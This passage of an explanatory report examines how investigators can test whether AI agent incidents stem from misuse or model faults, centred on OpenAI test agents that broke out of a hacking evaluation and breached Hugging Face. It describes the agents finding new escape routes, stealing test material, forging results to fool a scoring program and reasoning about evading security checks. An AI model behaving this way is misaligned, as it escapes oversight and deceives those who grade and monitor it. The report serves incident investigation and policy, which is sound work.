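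### The wrong remedy

A wrong or incomplete explanation does most of its harm when someone acts on it. The table shows what would happen if the authorities responded to each of four causes only by banning accounts or only by restricting open-weight releases.

| Main cause | Remedy that fits | If they only ban accounts | If they only restrict releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal directed a closed model | Close his accounts, arrest him, check customers better | The attack stops, unless he opens new accounts | He carries on, because nobody had released the model |
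| A criminal directed an open-weight model | Seize the machines, trace the payments, consider limits on later releases | He has no account with the developer to close | Later models may be harder to get, but existing copies keep running |
| The developer left a route out of a test | Close the route and monitor tests | Nothing changes, because the agents weren't customers | The next test can fail in the same way |
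| Training rewarded cheating | Repair the practice tasks, retrain the model and test it again | An honest customer's agent can do the same thing | Closed models with the same fault stay in use |

The last row matters most if several developers share the fault, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Suppose an agent running on an open-weight model escapes because of such a fault, and a government responds by banning the release of similar models. Businesses would move their work to closed models, some of which might have the same fault. The ban would help by making future agents easier to recall, but it would not make them less likely to escape.

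Banning a criminal's account does little about a training fault. Suppose customers give a closed model 10 million tasks a day, and the fault makes it break into somebody's computer, unprompted, in one of every 5 million tasks, or twice a day. A criminal who runs 1,000 tasks a day would account for one of these unprompted break-ins about every 14 years. The developer should still ban him for the crimes he orders, but other customers' agents will keep causing about two break-ins a day.

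OpenAI's repairs in early July fixed a real problem but missed a bigger one. On 5 and 6 July, its staff removed the password agents had been sharing, blocked the vulnerable parts of the software, limited what agents could ask it to do, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. On 8 July, the day after hacking tests resumed, agents found a new way to leave messages, in folder names, and reached the internet again. The repairs dealt with the routes staff knew about, but the models had learned to look for others.

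### Five days in July

Between 16 and 21 July, the public knew that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face but not whose agent it was. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model the attacker had used, "whether a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". A jailbroken model is one that a user has tricked into ignoring its safeguards. Both possibilities involve an outsider who chose a model and used it to attack Hugging Face. The attack actually came from a developer's test of its own models with some safeguards off, which neither possibility covered.

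According to Cameron, in *The five-day gap*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has since said that the company suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated. Another reason to suspect one was that the software controlling the agents looked as if it came from security research, although a criminal could have borrowed such software.

The agents' behaviour was just as ambiguous. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later timeline, noticed that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they asked only for a simulation. He concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). But a careful thief might do the same to avoid attention. In its first announcement, Hugging Face also wrote of separating real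 damage from "decoy activity", which implies that the attacker wanted to mislead it. It later found that most of the agents' actions had failed, so some of the apparent decoys may have been mistakes.

The stolen files were a better clue. The agents went after test material, including a private archive of hacking exercises, which would be worth much less to most criminals than customer data. Once Hugging Face knew who was responsible, it described the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on a test, in a passage Schneier quotes. An investigator could have suspected this earlier from the stolen files, but only by considering that an AI might have taken the answers for its own use.

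Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the stolen credentials, but Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, could not establish whether the bureau had opened an investigation. If it had, investigators would have traced the attack back through other people's property, because the intruders had used stolen Hugging Face credentials, an unprotected program belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and somebody's storage account on another service. The owners could truthfully have said that they knew nothing about the attack.

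The press also had little information. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, noted that nobody had publicly attributed the attack. It also mentioned that government hackers and cybercriminals were developing their own AI tools, and that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. Axios did not claim that an open-weight model was responsible, but readers might easily have drawn that incorrect conclusion.

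OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 17 July, as a customer worried that the intruder might have reached its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI staff to investigate their own agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left in the storage account. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, but it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. While investigating the attack, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. When the two companies compared their findings, they realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

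Without OpenAI's records, Hugging Face or the police might still have traced that server name to OpenAI. But they could have mistaken OpenAI for another victim whose machine the attacker had passed through, like the Modal customer. OpenAI could even have encouraged this mistake without lying, since somebody unauthorised really had taken control of its server. Investigators would then most likely have concluded that an unidentified criminal group or government had used a jailbroken or open-weight model. The remedies would have been based on that conclusion, and OpenAI's training would not have changed.

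Cameron points out that what a company must tell its insurer, its clients and the authorities may depend on who attacked it, and that it may have to decide before it knows. An early guess can therefore end up in several official documents, and people may be reluctant to correct them all later.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office spent more than a decade blaming people for shortfalls that its software could have created. From 1999, it installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by a company that became part of Fujitsu, in branches across the country. Most branches were run by sub-postmasters, self-employed people whom the Post Office held responsible for any money missing from their accounts. Horizon sometimes reported a shortfall when no money was missing. The Post Office treated many of these as theft or false accounting and brought most of the prosecutions itself.

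In July 2025, a public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report. Williams estimated that UK courts had convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and that prosecutors had tried and failed to convict another 50 to 60. About 10,000 people were eligible for financial redress. He considered it a real possibility that at least 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

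When an auditor found a shortfall, Post Office investigators already had a suspect, because the sub-postmaster was in charge of the money. Some sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting, often hoping to avoid a theft charge or prison. Each conviction made the next shortfall look more like theft, and added another case that the Post Office could lose if the software turned out to be faulty.

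The Post Office also had reasons not to look for faults. In 2010, a manager named Rod Ismay wrote an internal report defending Horizon. He warned that if the Post Office appeared to doubt the system, all its prosecutions would have to stop. In 2013, the barrister Simon Clarke had to remind the Post Office of its duty to keep evidence, after hearing of an instruction to shred the minutes of a call about problems with Horizon.

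The Post Office responded as it would to theft, making sub-postmasters repay the shortfalls and dismissing many of them. Their replacements then used the same software. Williams found that some Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the system could make errors. Even so, he wrote, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

The comparison with an AI agent outbreak is imperfect because many Horizon cases involved no crime, whereas escaped agents do real damage and a criminal may have launched them. A closer parallel would be a sub-postmaster who stole £500 from a branch that Horizon showed as £20,000 short. He would be guilty, but the software would still need fixing, as the Audi 5000 did.

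The Post Office also had unusual power over the people it blamed. It was the supposed victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor, while most sub-postmasters couldn't examine the software. An AI developer doesn't normally prosecute its users, and a victim such as Hugging Face can analyse thousands of an attacker's actions itself. But investigators of Horizon could have compared hundreds of similar complaints to find a common cause, whereas investigators of the first AI agent outbreak might have only one case.

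### How much is a developer's word worth?

When a developer blames a criminal, investigators should take the statement into account. They can estimate how much it should change their minds, as in this example with invented numbers.

Suppose misuse is the main cause of 800 out of 1,000 serious incidents, and a fault in the model is the main cause of the other 200. Suppose also that developers nearly always blame misuse when it is the main cause, but also blame it in 60% of the incidents where the model was at fault.

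| What the developer says | Misuse was the main cause | A model fault was the main cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Misuse" | 760 (95% of 800) | 120 (60% of 200) | 880 |
| "Our model was at fault" | 40 (5% of 800) | 80 (40% of 200) | 120 |

Before hearing from the developer, an investigator should think misuse is 80% likely. The developer is right in 760 of the 880 cases where it blames misuse, so its claim raises the probability to about 86%. The increase is small because the developer would probably have blamed misuse even if misuse wasn't the cause.

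If the developer instead admits a model fault, it is right in 80 out of 120 cases, so the probability of a model fault rises from 20% to about 67%. An admission is stronger evidence than a claim of misuse because developers admit a model fault eight times as often when there is one as when there isn't. They claim misuse only about 1.6 times as often when it is true as when it isn't.

An admission that the model was at fault is weaker evidence if it also benefits the developer. A company might have ignored a victim's complaints about a criminal user and would rather discuss its model's unexplained behaviour, or it might be about to sell shares and want its technology to sound powerful. If such companies blamed the model in 20% of misuse cases instead of 5%, there would be 160 mistaken or misleading admissions alongside the 80 correct ones, and an admission would raise the probability of a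 model fault only to 33%.

OpenAI's August admissions likewise deserve more weight than its July description of "hyperfocused" models, because the admissions were much harder to use as advertising.

Other evidence can matter more than the developer's statement. Suppose investigators recover the user's instructions and find that the agents did something quite different. This happens in 10% of misuse cases and 80% of model-fault cases, regardless of what the developer says. Of the 880 incidents that developers blamed on misuse, 76 misuse cases and 96 model-fault cases would fit this description. The probability of a model fault is therefore 56%, whereas an investigator who relied only on the developer's statement would have put it at 14%.

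## What would let outsiders test a developer's explanation?

Investigators need records to compare a user's instructions with what the agents did. If the agents ran on a closed model, the developer holds most of those records. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine some of its records. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

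### The terms OpenAI set

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards, in May, and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Nearly all the records the researchers read dated from 7 July or later.

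The researchers agreed to answer seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and repairs had worked.

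These limits affected which causes the researchers could confirm. They found that the test had contributed, partly because, by its creators' estimate, 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. They could not investigate whether training had contributed too. OpenAI published its own findings about training that day, so it wasn't hiding this cause, but the researchers had not seen OpenAI's report and had no mandate to check it. Readers therefore depend mainly on OpenAI's word for its most damaging admission, that its training rewarded cheating. A company has little reason to invent such an admission, but it could still be wrong about how much the faulty training mattered.

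OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. It limited the researchers to 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, although their private version had more than 100. It also removed some details of how it trained and used the research model. METR says at the front that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

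### What the researchers found

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The researchers concluded that most of the agents were mainly interested in how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it. Early accounts had said the agents wanted to steal the answers to a test. In a sample of 100 agents, understanding the scoring program was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. A developer can stop agents from stealing answers by storing the answers more securely, but agents that try to deceive whoever marks their work could undermine any test.

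At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained forged results. In some, the agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the forgeries the researchers found were small, obvious experiments, though they might have missed subtler ones. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program and showed only rare, weak signs of intent to deceive people. A handful considered telling a human what was going on, but none did.

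The researchers also checked whether they had the right transcripts. At first, OpenAI gave them about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, they picked messages from the board at random and tried to identify the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of these messages concerned Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

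It then invited the researchers back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and believed they had identified who wrote six more. They learned only on this third visit that agents had successfully forged results.

OpenAI deserves credit for helping to expose the gap in its own data, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed its analysis. But a less cooperative developer could mislead investigators by choosing which transcripts to hand over, without altering any of them. Investigators can guard against this by checking a random sample against a separate record, as the researchers did with the message board.

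### Was the investigation independent?

In the comments on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader complained that the team was much too small and the scope much too narrow. Another wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could edit the report and could refuse to invite the researchers next time. Others replied that OpenAI had let the researchers return twice for more data, and that having their report was much better than having only OpenAI's.

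The researchers acknowledged some of this pressure. They wrote that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions.

Those conclusions were unflattering to OpenAI, so the company probably didn't dictate them. Its influence over the questions is more concerning, because accurate answers about how agents reasoned can't show whether staff ignored a warning or whether a planned repair will work.

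Another objection was to the use of AI to analyse the evidence. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. It once missed a large amount of data, and another time invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

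GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the model didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked for a second review, the model suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents had approved it. The researchers saw no clear lies but could not rule them out.

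The researchers could not have read everything themselves in six days. With more time, they could have had models from other developers read the same transcripts, and then personally examined the disagreements. This would not remove every shared bias, but the main analysis would no longer rely on a model closely related to a suspected one.

### How to test whether the model was at fault

When a developer blames a criminal, it implies that the model would have behaved properly for an honest user. Investigators can test this, but they need more than the transcripts. Transcripts record what the model did and the reasons it gave, but Anthropic's withdrawn explanation showed that those reasons can be misleading.

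Investigators can look in the training records for similar behaviour and check whether the developer's scoring program rewarded it. They can also rerun the model from just before it misbehaved, as Anthropic did, changing one condition at a time.

Suppose the invoice fraudster had used a closed model. Investigators rerun his agent 1,000 times from the day before it stopped sending invoices, and it starts renting servers in 60 runs. They give the same job to an agent working for an honest shopkeeper, and that agent rents servers in 55 runs. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the fraudster's dishonesty probably had little effect. When they put another developer's model in the same software, it rents servers in only two runs. This would be strong evidence that the first model had a fault of its own.

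Reproducing rare behaviour requires many reruns. If a model does something harmful in one run out of 200, investigators who rerun it 122 times have a 54% chance of never seeing the behaviour. They would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A developer's statement that it "could not reproduce" a problem therefore means little unless the developer says how many times it tried.

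A developer can test whether a particular part of the training caused the fault by training a version of the model without that part and comparing the two. Researchers call this an ablation. It is expensive, and outsiders can't do it with a closed model unless the developer helps.

METR proposed investigations of this kind in late July, around the time OpenAI agreed to let METR's researchers in. METR wants developers to keep systematic records of incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. The first column below lists the access METR recommends, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The second shows what OpenAI provided in August.

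| Access METR recommends | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that most of the agents used |
| Complete transcripts | By the third visit, transcripts covering most of the activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None |
| Ablations, for the most thorough investigations | None |

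OpenAI had deactivated the research model, but it could have allowed supervised reruns on isolated machines. Without reruns, METR and Redwood could describe what the model had done but could not test explanations of why it had done it.

METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower one. The August investigation is a good example of the narrower kind, but it would be a poor substitute for a full investigation.

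### The UK institute's 122 runs

Outsiders can make some comparisons between models without a developer's records. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes an incident in the institute's own tests of models' hacking ability. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters. Cyber Daily reports that the institute discovered unusual activity on 28 July, began investigating within an hour and published its findings on 4 August.

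AISI carried out 122 runs with seven models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Willison's *Incident Report* (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that the attempts targeted real people and organisations but failed, with no known harm.

AISI put only part of the blame on the models. It listed five factors that might have contributed, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that these included the disabled safeguards and the lack of explicit instructions about what the agents must not do online. But if all seven models worked under the same conditions, those conditions can't explain why Mythos 5 took nearly all the unauthorised actions.

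The strength of this evidence depends on how many runs each model had. If AISI divided the 122 runs equally, Mythos 5 had about 17 of them, or 14%, but took 89% of the unauthorised actions, which would point strongly to the model. If Mythos 5 had 100 runs, or 82%, its share of the actions would be much less surprising. Several actions could also come from one run, so Mythos 5's 17 actions may not be independent pieces of evidence.

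AISI had designed the test and chosen the permissive conditions, so it had a reputation to protect. But it had no commercial stake in whether Claude or another company's model looked worse.

### When must a developer report an incident?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 each require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that all three laws define the term identically. It covers four kinds of event:

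1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. Deception by a model, even if nobody has yet suffered harm.

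Under the definition of deception, the model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" and must do so "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI use a broader term, "serious incident". The term covers any incident that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act requires developers of the most capable models on the EU market to report serious incidents.

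The table applies these definitions to the agents that took over the frozen-food company's warehouses, assuming they spoiled $50 million worth of food and hurt nobody.

| What the developer says happened | California and New York | EU, if the model is on sale there |
|---|---|---|
| "Misuse: a criminal told it to." | No report, because the damage is far below $1 billion | Probably a report, because serious harm to property counts whoever intended it |
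| "We lost control of it." | No report, because nobody was hurt | Probably a report, for the same reason |
| "It deceived us to get round our monitoring." | A report, if the deception also showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably a report, for the same reason |
| "It happened in an evaluation." | No report of deception that the evaluation was designed to elicit | Probably a report, since the harm was real |

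A developer's legal duty to report depends on what happened, however the developer describes it. But in California, a developer that finds that a criminal misused its model and stops investigating may never learn that the model also deceived it. Its explanation of misuse would be accurate, and it would see no reason to file a report.

Arnold and Llerena doubted that the state definition covered the Hugging Face intrusion. When they wrote in July, it was unclear whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the evaluation exception probably didn't apply, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking ability, not to elicit an attack on a real company. They considered catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy, since the intrusion caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

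METR's findings in August strengthened the case for deception. The agents had forged parts of their own transcripts and often reasoned about evading OpenAI's automated security checks. A lawyer could reply that the agents were mainly trying to fool a scoring program, which is different from subverting a developer's monitoring. Either way, the evidence came from an investigation that the reporting laws did not require. Arnold and Llerena make a similar criticism of the laws in general, because a developer may need a full investigation to discover whether it had to report an incident.

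Even a compulsory report may reveal little about the cause. California generally gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours. Arnold and Llerena say that the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. The EU code sets initial deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and later calls for a root-cause analysis that covers the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. That analysis is much more useful, but the developer still writes it.

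The EU deadlines begin when a developer learns that its model was involved, so slow attribution delays the report. It is also doubtful that the EU rules cover an unreleased prototype running inside an American company, like the model OpenAI's agents were mostly using.

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report unexpected behaviour, dangerous abilities and failed safeguards before anyone is badly hurt, including in unreleased models. They would also give agencies the power to investigate. They point out that companies that volunteer information now attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. If every company had to report at a lower threshold, honest companies would be at less of a disadvantage, though agencies would have to deal with more minor reports.

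### Who could make a developer cooperate?

After the German wiki story, OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for disclosing misalignment. A good standard would set the threshold and deadline for disclosure before an incident happened. It might have required OpenAI to disclose the wiki edits before reporters found them. But if OpenAI wrote and applied the standard itself, it would still decide which incidents qualified.

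OpenAI also supports mandatory outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Such audits could reveal weak monitoring, but an auditor who visits once a year might miss the few days in which an incident develops.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer and can watch its tests and training, would be present during an outbreak. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June might have asked why staff were letting the ExploitGym test continue after an alert. Such an evaluator would also already know what records existed when the company chose an explanation. But both commitments are voluntary, and evaluators who depend on a company for access may hesitate to criticise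 it, as METR's researchers acknowledged.

One LessWrong commenter wanted investigators to have the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents. The NTSB can demand evidence but cannot fine an airline or write safety rules. Manufacturers help it establish the facts, and it decides the probable cause itself. US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. A similar rule for AI would weaken one of a developer's legal reasons not to disclose a fault in its model, although victims could still use the underlying facts in court.

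Senator Edward Markey has proposed a board with some of these features. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, it would have five members and the power to subpoena evidence, but no regulatory role. It would have to publish its findings, and people could report near misses to it anonymously. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 18 November 2026) also describes a bipartisan proposal for a review board.

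A board with subpoena powers could have asked the questions about training and safeguards that OpenAI's agreement excluded. It would also need staff who understood AI training and enough computing power to repeat experiments. METR and Redwood used $400,000 worth of model access in six days without running the main model. Markey's board would focus on major incidents, particularly those affecting critical infrastructure, so it might not investigate a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

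The FRONTIER Act, which House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, would require frontier developers to report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the bill could be part of a package ready for a vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without him. Her new version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws that were less strict.

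Congress does not appear to have passed any of these bills. In November, House members launched an AI safety caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents, using its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence. The caucus cannot issue subpoenas, but congressional committees can. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

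None of these measures would give investigators routine access to the logs of agents that a private person runs on an open-weight model. The reporting laws apply to developers, and neither the company that released the weights nor an embedded evaluator would see those logs. A board could subpoena a hosting company for the contents of a rented server, but somebody would first have to identify the server, and the agents might have deleted the logs by then. Unlike METR and Redwood, investigators could download the model and rerun it without asking anyone's permission. But if the fraudster had altered his copy, they would need that copy too.
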